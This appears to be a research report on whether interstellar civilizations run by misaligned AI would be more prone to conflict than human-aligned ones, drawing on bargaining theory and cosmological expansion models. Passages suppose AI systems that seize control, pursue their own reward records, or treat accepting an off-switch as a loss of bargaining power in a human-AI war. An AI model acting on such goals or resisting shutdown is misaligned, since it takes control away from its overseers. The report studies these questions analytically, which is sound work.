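# Whether misaligned AI civilizations would be more prone to conflict than human-aligned ones

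## The question and the two kinds of civilization

If more than one civilization learns to spread between the stars, some of them will eventually meet. Long before then, each will probably have handed most of its decisions to AI, whose goals may or may not match those of the species that built it. Researchers call AI misaligned when it has goals that its makers did not intend. Would a civilization run by misaligned AI get into more conflict with its neighbours than one whose AI serves human wishes, and would its conflicts do more damage?

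The question comes up mostly among longtermists, who think people should give heavy weight to effects on the far future. They usually compare aligned and misaligned futures by what each civilization would build with its share of the universe. They pay much less attention to how each would deal with outsiders, although a war could destroy many of the resources it would build with. It is unclear which kind of civilization would be more prone to conflict. Humans have a long record of grudges and holy wars. An AI with a dull goal and no grudges might be easy to live alongside, though one with a strange goal might be very difficult if it had no interest in compromise.

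### How near the neighbours might be

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine might copy itself. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that waves of self-copying probes could cross the Milky Way in far less time than it has existed. Since no such probe has reached Earth, they concluded that nobody in the galaxy had ever launched one. If probes can cross a galaxy that easily, they can also travel between galaxies, and recent models of their spread cover the whole universe.

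The best known of these, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), describes "grabby" civilizations, which all expand at one speed, visibly change the space they hold and keep expanding until they meet each other. The model has three parameters. The first reflects the number of "hard steps" between dead matter and advanced life, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet has. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T grows as T to the power n, so with the paper's middle value of six, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most advanced life should then appear long after today, which makes humanity look strangely early, unless grabby civilizations soon take all the empty space and nobody can appear later. The paper estimates the second parameter, the birth rate, by treating humanity's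 date as a typical one for a grabby civilization to begin. The third parameter is expansion speed. We see no such civilizations in the sky, where slow expanders would show up as enormous patches but very fast ones would arrive not long after their own light, so the paper infers a speed of more than half that of light. With a power of six and exactly half light speed, the first meeting comes 0.5 to 2.2 billion years from now in the middle half of simulated cases. With a power of 12 and three quarters of light speed, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. Each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which at the paper's galaxy density would fill a cube roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years on a side (this report's conversion).

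*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the evolution of humans, or of something like them, was more predictable than the model implies, in which case humanity's date needs less explaining. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) does not use hard steps. Kipping assumes that galaxies give rise to expansions at a constant rate, sets a speed and a starting date, and solves for the rate that would have filled half the universe by now. If expansions could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, it is enough for one galaxy in a million to produce an expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, or one in a billion near light speed. Turning these thresholds into odds requires deciding what a person may infer from existing. One rule, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses with more observers. Under it, Kipping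 gives a rate λ a weight proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant that depends on speed and starting date, because a higher rate produces more civilizations like ours but leaves less untouched space for them to appear in. The weight is highest at the rate that would have filled about 63% of the universe. The self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist, gives almost no guidance. Kipping offers the calculation as a heuristic, and philosophers have not settled which rule is right.

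There may also be no other civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, estimated the number of civilizations from the usual chain of factors but included the full uncertainty in each, where earlier authors had often multiplied single best guesses. They found a substantial probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) starts from an expected count of one civilization per observable universe and gets a 42% chance that there is at least one other, given that we exist. (If civilizations arise independently, the chance of two or more is 26% and the chance of at least one is 63%; dividing the first by the second gives 42%.) That figure covers civilizations that communicate, whether or not they expand, in a volume much larger than anything leaving Earth could ever reach.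 The lack of visible signs of other civilizations is also weaker evidence of their absence than it seems. An infrared survey called G-HAT looked for galaxies where a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious case, but as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out, machines could expand without giving off such a signal. Hanson and colleagues accept that their argument for high expansion speeds fails if the changes civilizations make are subtle.

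Neighbouring civilizations are a serious possibility, but we can't assume they exist. The forum post *Colonialism in space* argues that civilizations, or the AIs they made, would likely have comparable power if they met after both had started expanding. That seems right for technology, since both would have had an enormous time before meeting to approach whatever limits physics sets. It is less clearly right for size, because the earliest civilizations tend to hold the most space in the simulations of Hanson and colleagues. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether their grabby civilizations would fight over territory or keep the peace when they meet. Only their estimate of final sizes assumes that each civilization stops at the border and keeps what it has.

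### What the two kinds include

A human-aligned civilization is an expanding civilization whose most powerful AI systems pursue what some or all humans want, under whatever process of reflection those humans adopt. The AI might be loyal to a single ruler who wants glory, obedience, or the humiliation of a rival. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI has solved the technical problem of alignment as completely as anyone. The AI might instead carry out the decisions of a democracy, which change with elections. Or it might act on the conclusions people reach after centuries of argument about what is worth wanting, which nobody can predict today.

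Alignment also doesn't guarantee competence. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want, even if it fails. Such an AI could want to keep the peace on behalf of its people and still misjudge what a neighbour will accept.

A misaligned civilization is an expanding civilization run by AI whose goals its makers did not intend. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, which represents any arbitrary goal that training might produce. Another possibility is an AI that pursues reward. Developers train many systems by scoring their behaviour, and a system might come to care about the score itself. Its civilization would then exist to protect and enlarge whatever records the score. A third possibility is an AI with a distorted copy of human values. An AI that learned from human writing and human approval could end up with most of what people care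 about, but with some values missing or exaggerated, such as a strong sense of justice and very little mercy. It might behave towards strangers much more like a human than like a paperclip maximizer, and it could also inherit human vices.

The definitions divide civilizations by whose wishes prevail, not by how kind they are, so a brutal empire with loyal AI counts as human-aligned and a generous AI that escaped its makers counts as misaligned. The differences within each kind could easily be larger than the average difference between them. Any general answer therefore depends heavily on how likely each sort of ruler and each sort of failure is, and nobody has good estimates for either.

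The neighbours may likewise come from an alien species that kept control of its AI or lost it. The comparison changes only the civilization that comes from Earth, so the same alien civilization faces a human-aligned one in the first case and a misaligned one in the second. What happens to the neighbours may matter as well. One reason to care about such meetings, according to Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects by Lukas Finnveden, is that some aliens, possibly only a few, would have values that overlap a good deal with human ones.

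### What "more prone to conflict" can mean

Conflict here means an outcome that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. War is the obvious case, but a ruinous arms race or a threat carried out against a target that would not give in can also qualify. Even with this definition, "more conflict-prone" has three meanings.

A more conflict-prone civilization might *start* more conflicts, by attacking first or by making demands that no neighbour could accept. It might also *end up in* more conflicts, including ones it did not start. A civilization that never attacks anyone and never gives in to extortion may still spend much of its history under attack if extortionists are common and do not believe it will resist. Or its conflicts might *cause more harm* when bargaining fails, even if that happens rarely.

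A civilization can get into conflict more often than another and still lose less to it. Suppose, for illustration, that one civilization fails to reach agreement in 10 out of 100 encounters, and each failure destroys 2% of what is at stake. Another fails in 1 out of 100, and each failure destroys 50%. The first gets into ten times as many conflicts, but its expected loss per encounter is 0.2% of what is at stake, compared with 0.5% for the second.

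Harm is the hardest of the three to compare, because conflict can destroy more than resources. Anyone who wants to put pressure on a civilization will target what it cares about. That means paperclips for a paperclip maximizer, which few others value, but people for a civilization that cares about people. A human-aligned civilization could therefore behave more peacefully and still have conflicts that involve more suffering. The following sections treat the three meanings separately, since a trait that makes a civilization better in one sense can make it worse in another.

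Four traits come up again and again in work on why bargaining fails, and they are the ones to compare:

- Attitude to risk: whether a civilization prefers a sure share of the disputed resources to a gamble on getting everything.
- Commitment: whether it can bind its own future choices in a way that others can verify.
- Threats: whether it makes them, and how much it stands to lose when others do.
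- Spiteful or fanatical values: whether it values the frustration of others for its own sake, or holds its aims with such certainty that no partial settlement will do.

### Who has raised the question

Nobody seems to have worked through this exact comparison, but several people have come close. The earliest is Tomasik (2014), whose essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a very large scale. Tomasik asks whether AI under human control or AI outside it would create more suffering in expectation, and leaves the answer open. That question is broader, since suffering need not come from conflict, but Tomasik already considers that human control might make matters worse. Researchers at the Center have since studied how bargaining between powerful AI systems can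 break down and what would make an AI spiteful. They usually consider several AI systems operating on Earth at once.

In *Project Ideas*, Finnveden asks which traits people should hope a misaligned AI has if it takes over. The suggestions include an absence of spite and diminishing returns to resources, so that the AI would not stake everything on winning more. This reasoning assumes that misaligned AIs could differ widely in how they treat other powerful actors, and that people might be able to influence which kind they get. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden considers futures with aligned AI and futures with misaligned AI separately. That paper is about whether civilizations too far apart ever to communicate could still have reason to cooperate because they reason in similar ways, and it does not cover border disputes.

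The most recent attempt is a series of posts by Riché (2025), *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*. One of its hypotheses is that a civilization descended from humanity would produce about as much value per unit of resources as other space-faring civilizations would. The introductory post, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, collects existing arguments without endorsing them, and several bear on conflict. One is that humans may be unusually compassionate compared with Earth's other animals, which would favour their descendants. Another is that a human civilization may cause more suffering than others because humans are sentient and conflicts may target what they value. The post also repeats Jim Buhler's 2023 question about whether the AIs of two civilizations would cooperate or come into conflict when they met, and what form that would take.

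Riché found no work that compares civilizations in this way in any depth. That comparison is also between human and alien ancestry, and a misaligned AI from Earth has human ancestry too. Whether it would bargain like its makers is a separate question, and the evidence has to come from bargaining theory, research on conflict between AI systems, and measurements of current models.

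## Why capable civilizations might still fight

War destroys things that both sides could have used. Two civilizations that expect to fight over a region of space could instead estimate how the war would end, divide the region accordingly and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. The more intelligent they are, the easier this ought to be. So it isn't obvious why a competent civilization, aligned or misaligned, would ever end up in a destructive conflict.

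Political scientists have long faced the same puzzle about states. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that many standard accounts of war explain why a leader might find fighting attractive, but not why the two sides failed to reach a settlement that both would have preferred.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting also destroys value, with A losing cA and B losing cB in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth p − cA to A on average, and A prefers any larger share to fighting. War is worth 1 − p − cB to B on average, so B prefers peace as long as A's share stays below p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace if A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. This bargaining range has width cA + cB.

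If p is 0.5 and both costs are 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A is much stronger and p is 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays just as wide, because the room for a deal depends on the costs of war rather than on relative strength.

These costs include more than physical damage. Fearon measures them relative to what a side hopes to gain, so a civilization with little use for the prize has a high cost of war even if it would suffer little damage. Values are therefore an input to the model. A civilization that grieves for every casualty has a higher cost than one that loses only machines it can rebuild.

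The result rests on three assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide the prize finely. Fearon considers all three mild for human states. When they hold, there is always a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, so an explanation of war has to show why the sides fail to agree on one.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) lists the possible causes of conflict between AGIs, meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. It assumes agents that maximize expected utility, which means they weigh the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the action with the highest total. The four main causes are private information, inability to commit, an indivisible prize with no way to hold a lottery for it, and miscoordination.

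### Private information

Suppose A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, which is 0.05 with probability q and 0.25 otherwise. As before, p is 0.5 and A's cost is 0.1. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. B will let A have up to 0.55 if it is resolute (the low cost) and up to 0.75 if it is reluctant (the high cost).

A can demand 0.55 and be sure of peace, or it can demand 0.75, which a reluctant B will accept but a resolute B will fight. War is worth only 0.4 to A. If q is the probability that B is resolute, the higher demand gives A an average of 0.75(1 − q) + 0.4q, or 0.75 − 0.35q. This is more than 0.55 whenever q is below about 0.57. At q = 0.5, the higher demand is worth 0.575, so a risk-neutral A will make it even though it leads to war half the time. Neither side has made a mistake, but each such war destroys 0.15 that they could have shared if A had known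 whether B was resolute.

If B tells A that it is resolute, A learns nothing, because a reluctant B would say the same thing to get a better deal. Fearon shows that announcements that carry no penalty don't change the risk of war, at least if A doesn't choose among its demands at random. A risky action, such as mobilizing an army, is more convincing because it could start a war, and a bluffing state might avoid that risk.

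Japan and Russia had this problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about their own largely untested army. Fearon notes that the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement that Japan's army was good. If the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, they might have lost the advantage that made winning possible.

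Hidden information explains some wars better than others, so two civilizations that knew everything about each other could still have reasons to fight. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Britain also became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

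### Inability to commit

Fearon describes two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a fair duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

In the bargaining model, let A win with probability pf if it strikes first and ps if B does. A will attack unless peace gives it at least pf − cA, and B will attack if A has more than ps + cB. No stable division exists if pf − ps is larger than cA + cB. For example, suppose both costs are 0.1 and A's chance of winning is 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.35 if B does. A would need at least 0.55 to hold back, but B would attack if A had more than 0.45. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been this large, but smaller ones still narrow the range of stable divisions and make other problems harder to solve.

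The size of such advantages in interstellar war is hard to estimate. A fleet moving at close to the speed of light arrives soon after the light that reveals it, which leaves the defender little time to prepare. But a civilization spread over many thousands of galaxies can't lose everything to one surprise attack, and the surviving part could retaliate.

The balance of power may also change over time. If A is about to become much stronger, it would like to promise B generous terms for the future, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise. B may then attack while it still can. Fearon points out that disliking the peace it would have to accept is reason enough for B to attack, even if it doesn't fear being attacked later. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the sides are patient, B fights when the sudden rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied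 by 1 − d, is greater than d. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, B fights when A's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points.

A concession can itself cause such a shift. Fearon gives the example of the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground has an advantage in the next dispute. A border region rich in matter and energy might give a civilization a similar advantage.

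Powell adds a cause of war that could matter a great deal to neighbours who expect to share a border for billions of years. Peace can use up a lot of resources if each side must guard against the other forever. Suppose an even split gives each side 0.5, but guarding the border uses up 0.15 of it. Peace is then worth 0.35 to each side, which is less than the 0.4 each would expect from a war after which the winner needs no guards. Both would gain by disarming if each could verify that the other had disarmed.

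### Indivisible prizes and miscoordination

Some prizes, such as a holy site or a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon grants that this could cause a rational war but thinks it rarely does, since rivals can usually offer payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for instance, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility alone never explains a war. War is itself a lottery for the prize, and it destroys lives and resources. A lottery with the same odds but no fighting would leave both sides better off, even if they enjoy risk. But the loser would still have an army after the draw and might refuse to accept the result. On this view, an indivisible prize is a commitment problem, and civilizations that could bind themselves to a lottery would not need to fight over one.

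Two sides can also fail to agree, even without secrets or broken promises, because many good agreements exist and they do not settle on the same one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If each is confident enough that the other will swerve, neither does and they crash. Similarly, two neighbouring civilizations might bind themselves at the same time to each demand 60% of the same region. Fearon leaves this out because he assumes that rational states will find a good equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. Clifton and colleagues assume only that each agent does what seems best given its beliefs, which can be wrong about what the other will do.

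### Is the list complete?

Clifton and colleagues argue informally that their full list is exhaustive for agents that maximize expected utility, apart from a few implausible edge cases. They begin with agents in equilibrium who know everything relevant about each other. Kalai and colleagues proved in a 2010 paper that if such agents can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can tie their choices to a shared random signal, then any feasible outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone is possible in equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must lack at least one of these two abilities.

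Agents may fight because they have secrets that they cannot or will not reveal. If they waste resources even though a good equilibrium exists, they have either settled on a bad equilibrium together or failed to settle on any. In the latter case, they may have aimed at different good outcomes, or one may have refused to cooperate because it feared that the other punishes cooperators. Clifton and colleagues consider this last possibility implausible.

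The division into cases looks sound, because agents are either in equilibrium or not, and a good equilibrium either exists or doesn't, but there are doubts about what happens within the cases. Clifton and colleagues treat a shared bad equilibrium as unlikely, but Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) models war as a costly bargaining process and finds that fully informed states can fight. Powell accepts that such equilibria exist but considers them a weak explanation for war, because nobody has a convincing theory of why states would choose a bad equilibrium when a better one is available to all of them.

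Differences in starting beliefs are harder to fit into Fearon's account. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, B thinks it has a 0.7 chance, and each would still lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A then wants at least 0.7 of the prize and B at least 0.6, so no division satisfies both. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, so every such disagreement would come from private information. But an agent can maximize expected utility whatever beliefs it starts with. Smith and Stam (2006) defend models in which rational states start with different beliefs. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, agree that such models are mathematically consistent but reject Smith and Stam's reasons for needing them.

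It seems less safe to assume that civilizations share starting beliefs than that states do. Human states can learn from a common record of past wars. Civilizations from different stars would probably agree about physics by the time they met, but neither would ever have seen a war like the one they were considering. If they had revealed everything and still disagreed, private information would no longer be the cause. They could perhaps let a simulated war decide, since each would expect to win and the simulation would destroy almost nothing. But they would have to agree that the simulation was accurate, and the loser would have to honour the result. The gap in the list is real but fairly narrow, because it doesn't matter for civilizations that can trust a common test and commit to its outcome.

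The list also treats each side as a single agent. Fearon deliberately leaves out wars that benefit leaders but harm soldiers and citizens. Powell describes a related case in which domestic factions cannot commit to a division of power, which leads to a war that a unified state would have avoided. A human-aligned civilization ruled by shifting coalitions might be vulnerable to this, while one obedient to a single ruler might not. A misaligned civilization could consist of one AI or many rival ones, so it would not necessarily be less vulnerable.

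Even with a complete list of the conditions that can lead to war, we could not tell how often conflict happens. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the private-information example, A may make the bold demand and still avoid war if B turns out to be reluctant to fight.

### What greater intelligence could fix

AI civilizations may be able to solve these problems in ways that human states cannot. Clifton and colleagues suggest that an AI could make a copy of itself and let its counterpart examine the copy until satisfied. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

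The ability to prove things can change bargaining a great deal. Suppose that B in the earlier example can prove how much harm war would do to it. A resolute B has reason to do so if A responds by offering it slightly better terms than war. A can offer those terms and still do better than it would by fighting, since peace leaves the two of them 0.15 more to share. If B offers no proof, A can conclude that B is reluctant and demand 0.75, which B will accept. They avoid war in both cases. Economists call this process unraveling. The strongest reveal themselves first, which exposes the next strongest, and so on. A reluctant B is worse off because it can no longer pass as resolute.

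Unraveling fails when proving one fact also reveals others that a rival could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country with a strong army and one weak point, which could be in either of two places. Its rival won't risk a sneak attack without knowing which place is weak. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also find the weak point, so the country refuses inspection. If the rival thinks the army is unlikely enough to be strong, they go to war.

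DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side hands its decisions to a device that can check the other side's device. The device reveals its owner's secrets only if the other device would reveal secrets in return and keep to the agreed bargain. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. The strong country could then show its strength to a rival already bound not to exploit what it learns. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each side gets at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it.

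Such devices get stuck in an endless loop if A's program cooperates only after checking that B's would cooperate, and B's program does the same. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with programs that cooperate without checking on rare, coordinated occasions. If the chance of this is ε, a cheater can gain at most (1 − ε)^(−2) − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

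Each side still has to prove that the program it shows is the one that controls its behaviour, and letting others read that program may expose the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AIs into a sealed environment, where they inspect each other and report only what both programs allow. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the environment deletes its contents. No present-day AI or human institution is this transparent, and they offer the scheme as an ideal standard. They also warn that AIs trained independently may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Developers around different stars could not have coordinated, although their AIs might have a very long time to study each other after contact.

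### Why intelligence may not be enough

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why very capable AIs might still fight. One is the pressure they face early on, while AI is developing quickly. An AI that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind its rivals, and some AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can verify a treaty. Civilizations that meet after hundreds of millions of years should be long past this stage, but it could still affect them if choices made in a hurry became permanent, for example if an AI locked in a policy of never allowing inspection.

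Limits on computation could last much longer. A civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a neighbour can discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computation. Distance makes this harder. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, a civilization can end up hundreds of millions of light-years across, so news from the far side takes hundreds of millions of years to arrive. A neighbour might inspect a copy that accurately reflects its makers as they were when they sent it, but is a poor guide to what distant regions have since become.

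Incompatible commitments are the remaining reason, and transparency alone doesn't prevent them. Two civilizations that can each bind themselves perfectly may still commit to demands that can't both be met. Better tools for commitment can even make this more likely, so partial progress can be harmful. Clifton and colleagues point out that slightly more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats, some of which they would have to carry out.

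On balance, mature civilizations should have much less trouble with secrets and broken promises than human states do, if verification across such distances is possible at all. There is less reason to expect them to have solved the problem of choosing among good agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton also leave this problem open in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, where they call coordination a key priority for research because commitment and disclosure devices help but are not enough.

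### A comparison with war between AI and humans

The closest existing application of this theory to AI is Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which considers conflict on Earth between humanity and AI systems that are about as powerful and have conflicting goals. Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong between humans and these systems.

Each side would find it hard to judge its chances. Scores on AI tests cannot be converted into odds of winning a war, there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. Humans might also be overconfident if they think of AI as a mere tool. The balance of power would also shift quickly, because AI can improve suddenly and may help to improve itself. Even a compromise could change the balance, because an AI that agrees to have an off-switch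 gives up much of its bargaining power.

Goldstein is also concerned about how the sides would keep a war limited. People often rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone, such as stopping at a coastline or never using nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. A side that goes all out against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these numbers, a side does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. That confidence is hard to reach without shared customs, and an AI may have no cities or civilians for a custom to protect.

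The concerns about information and focal points apply at least as well to civilizations that evolved apart, since they would have no common history. The argument about power seems weaker for them. If both have come close to the limits of technology before they meet, neither should expect the other to suddenly double its strength. Goldstein's remedies also transfer poorly. People can measure the AI they are building, limit its growth or design it to think more like a human, but a civilization could not redesign another that evolved separately.

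### Which causes depend on values

Most of these causes depend partly on factors that would affect aligned and misaligned civilizations alike, and partly on what a civilization wants.

| Cause | Much the same for both kinds | Where values come in |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Military secrets, limits of computation, distance | How much a side minds war, and whether it accepts inspection |
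| Inability to commit | First-strike advantages, shifts in power, the cost of guarding a border | How large an advantage it takes to make war worthwhile |
| Indivisible prizes | Few physical resources are indivisible | Whether a goal rules out sharing |
| Miscoordination | No common history or customs | Which splits seem fair, and how firmly a side insists on them |
| Different starting beliefs | Separate origins | Probably little |

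The problems in the middle column add roughly the same danger to both futures, because the comparison keeps the alien neighbour fixed. They still affect how much alignment matters. Alignment changes little if hidden weapons and sudden attacks would ruin most encounters whatever the parties want, but if advanced civilizations can solve those problems, a larger share of the remaining conflict comes from values.

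Values also affect how much damage the other causes do. Peace is still possible despite a first-strike advantage if pf − ps is smaller than cA + cB, and despite mutual optimism if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 1 + cA + cB. In both cases, the sum of the costs acts as a safety margin. Spite and a taste for risk shrink the bargaining range, so secrets, fears and misjudgements can start a war that a more cautious pair of civilizations would avoid.

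The private-information example illustrates the size of this effect. If cL and cH are B's two possible costs, A makes the bold demand whenever q is below (cH − cL)/(cH + cA). When war costs A 0.1, this limit is about 0.57. If A minds war more, with a cost of 0.3, the limit drops to 0.36. If war costs A only 0.02, the limit rises to 0.74, and A will risk war even when B is probably resolute.

The same reluctance weakens a civilization's position when others make the demands. In the example, B keeps 0.45 of the prize if it is known to have the low cost of war, but only 0.25 if it is known to have the high cost. A civilization with billions of people to protect may therefore start fewer wars than a paperclip maximizer with replaceable factories, but get worse terms from its neighbours. But it is far from certain that human-aligned civilizations would be the more reluctant ones. A ruler who wants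 glory may care little about deaths, and a misaligned AI that cares only about keeping its reward records safe might fear war more than any human government.

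## Attitudes to risk

Fearon's proof that some settlement is always better for both sides than war assumes that neither side likes to gamble. If one does, there may be no settlement that both prefer to war. Even when such a settlement exists, a civilization's attitude to risk affects how hard it will push a neighbour whose resolve it can't judge.

Economists describe this attitude with a utility function, which assigns a number to each quantity of resources. The agent prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. If each additional galaxy adds less utility than the one before, the function is concave and the agent is risk-averse in resources: it would rather have one galaxy for sure than an even chance of two or none. If every galaxy adds the same amount, the function is linear and the agent is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average number of galaxies. If each galaxy adds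 more than the last, the function is convex and the agent prefers the gamble. These preferences don't require any feelings about danger, since a civilization may prefer the sure galaxy simply because it has little use for a second.

### When a settlement beats a war

Suppose two equally strong sides dispute a region worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. If they fight, each side has an even chance of ending up with 0.8 or with nothing. Let both have the utility function x^γ, where x is the share a side gets and γ sets the curvature. War then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8^γ, the same as getting a share of 0.8 × 0.5^(1/γ) for certain.

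| Utility | Shape | Sure share that is as good as war | A's share in divisions that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | Concave | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| γ = 1 | Linear | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| γ = 2 | Convex | about 0.57 | None |

With square-root utility (γ = 0.5), the bargaining range is three times as wide as it is for risk-neutral sides. With γ = 2, the two sides together want about 1.13 times the whole region, so no division satisfies both. Powell's point about lotteries still holds, because a binding coin toss for the undamaged region has an average utility of 0.5, compared with 0.32 for war.

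A mild taste for risk doesn't rule out a peaceful division. If both sides have the same γ, the range of divisions they both prefer to war disappears only when γ is above about 1.47. One cautious side may also be enough to make such a division possible. If A has γ = 0.5 and B has γ = 2, any division that gives A between 0.2 and 0.43 is better for both than war, although A always gets less than half.

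A ruler who wants to be the only emperor would have convex utility, because half an empire is worth much less than half as much to them as a whole one. An AI would also have convex utility if its project needed most of the region to work at all.

Attitude to risk matters just as much when one side has private information. In the earlier private-information example, a risk-neutral A demanded 0.75 instead of a safe 0.55 whenever q, the probability that B was resolute, was below about 0.57. If A instead has square-root utility and B is unchanged, the safe demand gives A a utility of 0.742, while demanding 0.75 gives it 0.866 if B concedes and 0.447 if B fights. A then demands 0.75 only when q is below about 0.30. If q is 0.4, a risk-neutral A ends up at war in 40% of encounters and the risk-averse A in none. An A with γ = 2 demands 0.75 whatever q is, because it would rather fight than accept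 0.55.

### The price of caution

Cautious civilizations get worse terms when they bargain for peace. In John Nash's bargaining model, two sides choose the division that maximizes the product of their utility gains over having no agreement. Two sides with the same attitude to risk split the region evenly, however cautious they are. If A has square-root utility and B is risk-neutral, A gets only about 0.385. Models in which the sides take turns making offers, and talks might collapse after each one, give a similar result because the side that fears a collapse more concedes more. A does worst if B can make a single final offer and knows how cautious A is. B then needs to offer only slightly more than 0.2, whereas a risk-neutral A would have rejected anything below 0.4.

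A cautious civilization therefore has a reason to hide its caution. It might pretend to be reckless, or let a bolder AI negotiate for it. Both make war more likely, because a neighbour may not believe the pretence and the bolder AI might actually fight.

When A concedes resources out of caution, the neighbour gains them, whereas resources destroyed in a war are lost to everyone. Someone who thinks the neighbour would use the resources well should mind the concession less.

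### Would a misaligned AI care less about risk?

The usual argument that misaligned AI civilizations would be more prone to conflict assumes that they would have simple goals. Twice as much matter makes twice as many paperclips, so an AI that wants to maximize the expected number of paperclips has no reason to prefer a safe share to a gamble with the same expected payoff. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers such an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying.

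In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon mentions a question from the judge Richard Posner about whether people would prefer a guaranteed happy life in the United States or a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years. Most people apparently choose the guaranteed life. Salamon would take the gamble, but suggests that nearly everyone becomes cautious if the chance is small enough, such as one in 10^20.

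People's preferences about their own lives are a poor guide to what they would do with distant galaxies. One person could hardly use a whole galaxy, but someone who wants to maximize total happiness could fill each additional galaxy with happy people, so the millionth would be worth as much to them as the first. That person would be as risk-neutral about resources as a paperclip maximizer, and many longtermists have values of roughly this kind.

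A human-aligned civilization would probably contain both people with modest wishes and people with linear values. A small part of the home galaxy could satisfy the first group, who might trade away their claims on the rest for more of what they want nearby. The people with linear values would then decide what happens to distant galaxies, where border disputes would arise. A civilization of mostly cautious citizens could therefore have a risk-neutral foreign policy, unless its constitution prevented such trades.

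Misaligned goals may be easy to satisfy. Shulman argues in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that very different goals lead to risk aversion in resources, with only a narrow class of exceptions. Salamon's talk illustrates this with an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to a limit of n. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough, and the AI prefers that share to a 10% chance of getting everything. If making n copies takes the whole universe, the AI prefers the gamble.

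The result is less obvious when n is far larger than the universe could hold. The AI may then care mostly about the slim chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. Testing for this doesn't require a whole universe, so Salamon suggests that this AI might be fairly cautious too. That argument seems weaker for civilizations that meet after hundreds of millions of years, because they would have had time for most of the experiments. If they had found nothing, the AI might go back to treating every galaxy as equally valuable, or it might keep betting on whatever small chance remained.

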